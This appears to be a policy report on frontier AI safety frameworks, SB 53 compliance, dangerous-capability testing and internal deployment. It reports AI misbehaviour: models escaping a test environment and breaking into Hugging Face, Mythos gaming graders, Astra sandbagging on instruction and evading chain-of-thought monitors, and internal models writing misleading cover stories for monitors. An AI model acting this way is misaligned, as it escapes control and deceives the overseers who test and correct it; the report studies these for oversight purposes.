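OpenAI's looser wording caused a dispute in July 2026, after two of its models escaped a test environment through a zero-day flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked several specialists whether the models had crossed the threshold, which is worded the same way in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than those the models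 exploited. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

The consequence of crossing the threshold was also hard to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this level Critical and commits the company to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the document does not specify them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads were also waiting, but some that met new security requirements had continued. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released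 the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

These delays were costly, and the framework probably contributed to them, along with the shock of the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders cannot judge whether they amounted to the promised halt, because OpenAI was still working out the standard it would have to meet to end one.

Exact numerical limits have problems too. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, gives the example of xAI. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%, which met the limit even though the model still lied nearly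 half the time. The exact number made the first release easy to challenge, but it also gave xAI a target to stay just below.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Most published frameworks are closer to the vague example than the checkable one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

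Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
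| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Many of the low scores had similar causes. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them. For big decisions such as pausing development, most used noncommittal phrases like "may consider", and it was unclear who had the final say. Several judged their risk relative to that of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

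The percentages depend a good deal on the criteria chosen. These build on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of this study. The authors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study also checks only whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss than the overall scores, because every practice that counts towards it was already in at least one company's framework.

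At least two of the twelve companies have since changed their documents, so the study's scores for them are a poor guide to their present commitments. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and a third version of its main policy in February 2026. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and by August it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

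### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of the duty to comply came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's screening tests.

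Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are measures to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards, breaking its own framework and therefore California law.

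OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had already said this in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

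The disputed wording is in a table, where the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the cybersecurity row, in the column that describes the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is plausible if each safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it. But in the long-range autonomy entry of a second table, OpenAI already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it also depended on autonomy.

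*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from well before the dispute, offers a more neutral reading, in which a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's interpretation seems better, but the word "probably" suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity after the fact.

OpenAI's defence also depended on assessing long-range autonomy, for which the company admitted it had no robust tests. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. A spokesperson said that these substitutes and the judgement of internal experts had shown no such ability. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work.

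The system card contains evidence for both positions. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but it failed every multi-stage attack scenario in one test suite set by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not in real time and would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. So if the requirement did apply, OpenAI had probably not met it.

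Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and criticised OpenAI for neither following its plan nor updating it before the release. If a court agreed with Calvin, OpenAI's good faith might protect it from a charge of misleading the public, but less obviously from a charge of failing to comply with its framework.

The complaint has had no public legal outcome. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Johnston raised the matter again in July, arguing that the safeguards should now apply even on OpenAI's reading because the models in the Hugging Face breach had reportedly worked on their own for days. By then, OpenAI had told the public that its framework under California law was a different document, which does not contain the disputed requirement.

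### Changing the framework

SB 53 lets a large developer change the commitments in its safety framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The law also doesn't define "material" or stop a developer from replacing a strict rule with a lax one.

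The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company might use a new rule before the public has seen it. For example, a developer could drop its outside-testing requirement on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. A regulator could argue that the old framework still bound the company on 2 March because it was the published version. The text is unclear on this, so a cautious developer would publish the new framework before relying on it.

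OpenAI could have used this procedure in February by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and publishing the new wording with its reasons. Instead, it described its note in the system card as a clarification. But if the original text meant what the Midas Project thought, the note was arguably a material modification.

The duty to give reasons should still make it easier to see when developers weaken their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear explanation, and observed that outsiders need change logs to tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. OpenAI now promises to keep such a log and publish it within the legal deadline. It also says it will present material changes to a committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

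### The incentive to promise less

Once a company can be penalised for breaking the promises in its safety framework, each additional promise adds legal risk. The legally safest framework covers all ten matters and commits the company to as little as possible.

Gallagher argues that Anthropic's recent conduct fits this pattern. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to apply a certain safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, which left the detailed promises in a policy that the company is not legally bound to follow. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that policy's core commitment to pause development if it could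 not meet its safety thresholds.

OpenAI made a similar division in May. Its Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Critical threshold for cyberattacks almost word for word but leaves out the promise to halt development. That promise remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the "foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document.

There are legitimate reasons for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the thresholds in SB 53. The newer framework also adds risk tiers for loss of control. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary document, because it prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk wherever they appear. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise is harder to take action against than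 one that breaks its official framework, because anyone doing so would have to show that the promise was misleading.

The timing of the two compliance documents suggests that legal exposure shaped them. Legal exposure explains changes to the voluntary policies less well, since some of those came before the law. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less demanding category. It also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival.

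Anthropic's leaders gave competitive reasons too. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that staff were under great pressure to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because admitting that it had could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make the underlying risk assessments less trustworthy.

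Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write minimum standards, as one does for American company accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against fixing such standards in legislation, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards would be best. A smaller reform would be to make companies publish a weaker rule some weeks before relying on it. They could still change their commitments, but could no longer do so just before a release and explain afterwards. The delay would not improve a framework that had little in it from the start.

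## Testing a model during development and reporting the results

The thresholds in a safety framework matter only if someone tests models against them. Developers do most of this testing themselves, starting while a model is still in training. The public usually learns the results from a system card, a long document that the company publishes with a major model. The system card can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. No American law prescribes how to run the tests or how much detail to publish, so readers can check some results closely but must take others on trust.

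### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers first choose a threat by deciding who might do the harm, how they would do it and which step they would need help with. They then devise a task that resembles that step, because they cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. Readers need to know how closely the task matches the real step.

Developers also choose which version of the model to test. They save snapshots throughout training and often keep a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testing the finished version shows what an ordinary customer could get out of the model. Testing the helpful-only version shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards, so it is better for measuring ability. The date of the snapshot also matters, because later training may add abilities.

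Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and they rewrite their prompts when the model fails for trivial reasons. Small mistakes in elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of text even when they could handle a million. It had to rerun tests on an earlier model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos.

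Scoring requires checking how a model got its answers, because models sometimes cheat. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos had to build a forecasting program. It found the data the grader would use and trained the program on that data. In another, it had to speed up a training program, and it moved the work outside the timed section. Anthropic threw out those runs, but a reader who sees only a final score cannot tell whether anyone checked for cheating.

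Finally, the testers compare the score with a threshold they should have set in advance, and someone at the company decides what to do. The table lists what a report needs to include at each step. The last column gives Anthropic's answers for a trial of whether Mythos could help biologists write laboratory instructions for producing a virus.

| Step | What a reader needs to know | Anthropic's virology trial |
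|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do the harm, and what the model would contribute | People with basic technical training making a known weapon |
| Model | Version, date and active safeguards | A helpful-only version from an earlier, undated snapshot |
| Elicitation | Tools, time, number of attempts and the testers' skills | Search and research tools; 16 hours over three days; biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background |
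| Score | Marking scheme, number of trials, any runs left out | 96 points and 18 possible fatal errors; 12 participants |
| Threshold | The line, and the reason for it | An average of fewer than 1.8 fatal errors |
| Decision | Who decided, and on what other evidence | The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also weighed expert reviews and automated tests |

Another laboratory could run a similar trial from this description, but it would need the marking scheme and the snapshot to repeat this one.

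### What a failed test leaves open

A single success can be better evidence of what a model can do than many failures. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser even once, it has the ability to do so, provided that nobody helped and the solution was not in its training data. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or too few attempts, or deliberately underperformed.

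The number of attempts limits what failures can show. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 50 attempts:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that never succeeded in 50 trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limits.

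These figures also depend on the trials being independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 50 trials consist of five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task. The trials then provide only ten independent observations, and the limit rises from 5.8% to 26%. The calculation also does not account for a more skilful tester, who might get better results from the same model.

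Trials with human participants are usually small. In a second biology trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhD-level training up to 16 hours each to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos's help. Outside experts did not judge any plan to be both heavily dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. With no successes in ten, the true rate among such people could still be as high as 26%. Anthropic's overall conclusion is more secure than this trial alone would make it, because the company had other evidence. For example, more than a dozen specialists probed the model, and none gave it the top rating for usefulness.

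A report should give the number of trials next to every score. Zero successes in 50 trials and zero in 1,000 both give a score of 0%, but the upper bound on the true success rate is about twenty times lower in the second case.

### Biology, hacking and AI research

In the virology trial, participants had to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders looked for 18 errors that would each ruin it. The twelve people who used Mythos averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But its average was well above the threshold of 1.8 errors, and nobody produced a complete procedure. In five runs without a human participant, Mythos averaged 4.0 errors.

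The trial is reassuring in some respects, because the participants had more training than the people Anthropic is worried about and only had to write the procedure, which is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. But a determined group could spend months on the problem rather than 16 hours. The averages are also rather noisy. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because it had four days instead of three.

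Results from automated biology tests were more concerning. Mythos scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic's cutoff was 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. That seems the right way to handle an ambiguous result, because the company could act without first settling what the tests showed.

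OpenAI's tests of its model Astra illustrate how a developer can establish that a model has an ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the solutions might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate exercises led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

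Astra could not have memorised flaws that were still unknown, so these results are hard to dispute. But they do not quite meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. One version of that definition requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI's public account describes far fewer, and the company's experts had to judge that the ability would carry over to others.

Tests of automated AI research face a different problem because models now pass them. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that could compress two years of progress in the field into one. Anthropic could use its older tests to show that a model was well short of this, because the model failed at tasks that any such system would need to manage, but Mythos succeeded at them. For example, it sped up a training program by a factor of 52, and Anthropic regards a speedup of more than 4 times on this task as equivalent to four to eight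 hours of skilled human work.

Anthropic therefore turned to less direct evidence. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date it used to separate the two periods. It attributed the change to human research rather than to help from AI. Staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. The company thought this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because experiments also need computing power. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher.

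One set of outside testers gave Mythos an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, against two for Opus 4.6, even though the testers had little time and could run few experiments. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the recent advances, and it could not publish the details without revealing research secrets. Some external reviewers saw more, so other readers have to rely on them. (The review of whole risk reports is a matter for third-party audits.)

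By November, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, the first time it had released a model at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests behind its ratings from "additional informational assessments", a helpful distinction that other developers could copy. Some of the newer tests are still hard to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of a simulated laboratory test for which OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. In another exercise, two experts tried to draw dangerous ideas out of the model and found it weak at inventing new biological threats. OpenAI published that verdict but withheld the findings because they might help someone cause harm. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody outside the exercise can check the conclusion.

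### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that it is being tested, for example because a scenario is too neat or resembles a known benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model sometimes reveals it in its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the evidence from results that suggest a model is safe. A model that fails at a dangerous task may be underperforming on purpose, and one that obeys its instructions may be doing so because it expects someone to check. However, a model that breaks into a server has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

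OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, it managed to do so. OpenAI therefore might not notice if a similar model underperformed on its own initiative. The result does not show that Astra underperforms without instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor.

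After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed a test to find out whether models given very hard hacking problems would attack tempting targets nearby instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If there were 50 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on Astra's true rate would be 5.8%, and with 1,000 tests it would be 0.3%. But no number of tests can rule out the possibility that Astra recognised the trap and would behave differently outside it. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended its system card to say that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and listed evaluation awareness among the reasons.

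Citing the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks it safe to assume that future models in the series will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because counting remarks in a chain of thought measures only the awareness that a model puts into words. An increase could partly mean that the model comments on its situation more often. For the same reason, a low count would not show that a model was unaware.

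Developers can reduce the problem by testing models on real work instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI did this when it simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers measured awareness of being tested that Mythos did not express in words, and experimented with suppressing the internal patterns associated with it. At a minimum, a report should state how often the model mentioned being tested, in which tests, and whether it behaved differently when it did.

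### Summaries for the public and full reports for the EU

Most of this detail is voluntary in the United States. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments, but a few paragraphs could probably satisfy that requirement. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail from its signatories, in a Model Report that they send to the Commission's AI Office.

| | California transparency report | EU Model Report |
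|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| Timing | By the day of release | By the day the model enters the EU market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer supplies an interim report |
| Test results | A summary | Results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Test conditions | Not required | Why the developer chose these tests, and what access and resources the testers had |
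| Outside evaluators | How far they were involved | Their reports, where available, or the reasons for having none |
| Decision | Steps taken under the framework | Why the risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would undermine that reasoning |
| Updates | A new report for a new or substantially modified model | After significant changes, and generally every six months for the developer's most capable models |

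The random samples are probably the most useful difference. An official who reads five complete attempts at a hacking task can see whether the model was close to succeeding, whether its tools worked and whether it seemed to detect that it was being tested. Because the samples are random, the company cannot pick the five most reassuring ones. The AI Office can ask for more if five are not enough.

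The public cannot compare the Model Report with the system card, so if a company told the AI Office that a result was marginal and told everyone else that it was comfortable, only the AI Office would know. Anyone can read the Californian report, but it need not contain much worth checking. California could improve it without adding much burden by requiring the model version, the number of trials and the elicitation method for each test that informed the decision to release. These facts would rarely help an attacker, and the larger companies already publish many of them.

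### How the Mythos and Astra findings came out

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos would be unusually capable. It therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before giving staff broad access, the first time it had done so. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic told the public about the model six weeks later, on 7 April, in a system card of more than 240 pages. By then, outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested the model.

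According to its system card, Mythos could both find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic therefore gave access only to partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model for security work. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company thus made one of its most important safety decisions of the year outside the policy meant to govern its response to dangerous models.

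OpenAI published its finding about Astra much sooner. Its notice that the model might be Critical, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came out on 7 August, the day after the company reached that conclusion and 27 days before release. Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would arrange for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

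The August notice contained no scores and did not name the tests, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI was being careful, alarmist or just seeking publicity. The ExploitBench results and the account of the browser attack came out on 1 September, two days before release. But security teams, rival developers and officials not already in touch with the company had almost four weeks' warning that such a model was coming. Publishing a bare notice first and the evidence later is a reasonable way to disclose a provisional finding, although two days was too short for anyone to examine the evidence.

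Both companies then limited access. Mythos went only to selected partners. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to give its most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first, and later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at the Critical level, and that the company was also isolating its testing environments more thoroughly.

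The law played a small part in these disclosures. Anthropic probably owed California a transparency report when it gave Mythos to its partners, because SB 53's reporting requirement applies even without a public launch, and the model's card could serve as that report. The state laws did not require OpenAI's notice of 7 August. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to the development stage by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. It did not propose that companies publish test results before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told the reporter that such rules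 could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

### Testing by the US government

The government can learn about an unreleased model by testing it. The Commerce Department runs the main federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the department announced the centre's voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring of 2026, while the White House was still deciding how to respond to Mythos. The article also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's abilities, so holding back one company's model could gain only a little time.

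President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel and directed agencies to develop classified tests for advanced hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The next step is a limited release to "trusted partners" whom the company and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval, according to both Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

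Thirty days is enough for useful testing but not generous. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first suspicion about Astra to a firm rating, even with its own experts, unlimited access to the model and a good idea of what to look for. Government testers would need to prepare before the month starts and have the helpful-only version, or they might spend much of their time measuring the model's safeguards instead of its abilities.

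The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. The export controls on Mythos and Fable came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that it did so at the government's request. The company received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these events amount to a licensing system with no basis in legislation. It also says that the administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

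The think tank's account of the pressure is persuasive, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose access to much of its market will find it hard to refuse a request. Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise businesses, expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but warn that those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Mythos and GPT-5.6 are only two cases, though, and without the text of the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether they were exceptional.

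Government testing contributes less to transparency because the tests are classified. The public may never learn what the threshold is or by how much a model exceeded it, and OpenAI's approval in July came without a published test report. There are also doubts about the testers' independence. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. A centre under political direction could still test well, but it would be harder to interpret why it had said nothing about a model.

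Testing before release can also miss risks that arise when a developer runs a model without its public safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government cleared for broad release on 8 July, was one of two models that broke into Hugging Face that month during one of OpenAI's own hacking evaluations. The models were running without the safeguards that protect the public version. OpenAI's later tests suggested that those safeguards would have prevented the attack, so a government review of the version meant for customers could have found nothing wrong.

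## Reporting on models used only inside the company

Reports tied to a release describe the version that customers will get and come out when customers get it. By then, the developer may have used the model for months. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos for six weeks before the company told the public about it. If a developer never releases a model, it never has to publish one of these reports on it.

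In that time, a model may write code for the company's own systems, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that has the wrong goals or that an intruder has tampered with could distort safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the successor's training data. A transparency report on the successor would come too late to prevent any of this.

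### Stronger models than the public can use

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. One proposal under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders want to stop training new ones. The sources also said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

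The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is. In the replies Mills quotes, however, neither company disputed that it exists. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. There is also public evidence of the gap, as an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

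If companies do keep their strongest models to themselves, rules that require public reports only when a model is released will be least likely to cover the models that companies consider most dangerous. Mills mentions that companies could still offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. California might still not require a transparency report if customers received only a model's results.

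### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one, as Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself*. That evidence has to come from inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

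The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then studied how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). In August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached level 5. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February.

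Anthropic reported that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that a real-time monitor blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These figures are more specific than SB 53 requires, but they don't measure how many harmful actions both systems missed.

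One reason to treat the 26% figure with caution is that Claude did the rating. Another is that AI changes what work a company does, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out. If agents make it easy to run a thousand minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share of the work rises even though people still make every important decision.

The speed of progress is closer to what outsiders want to know, but it is harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied it for 11 weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls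 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

Staff surveys are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, but the company estimated that doubling its overall pace through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that speeding up each person's work about fivefold would be enough. If so, the reported fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to a doubling.

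The wording of a public report can also obscure an estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it would have fitted an estimate of 1.3 equally well. A company that publishes such a figure should therefore give the estimate, its range and the method.

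### What the laws require now

Large developers say publicly in their California safety frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, but they report their findings only to the state, in the regular summaries that SB 53 requires. These summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not prescribe an assessment, list the tests it should include or specify what a summary must contain. The Office of Emergency Services accepts the summaries through a secure portal. Its web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence without adding guidance on content.

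A company that assessed nothing in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. The company must also follow its framework, which partly closes this gap. If the framework requires an assessment before each new model goes into internal use, the company must carry it out and then summarize it. A company whose framework covers internal models only "in some cases", as OpenAI's does, can more easily avoid both.

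| | When the duty applies | Schedule | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State staff with a specific need to know |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to | Authorised staff, and other government bodies at the office's discretion |
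| Illinois | Apparently from 1 January 2027 | Every three months, or another schedule, apparently with the state agency's agreement | State staff with a specific need to know, and the company's auditor from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | When the model enters the EU market | With the Model Report and its updates | The AI Office |

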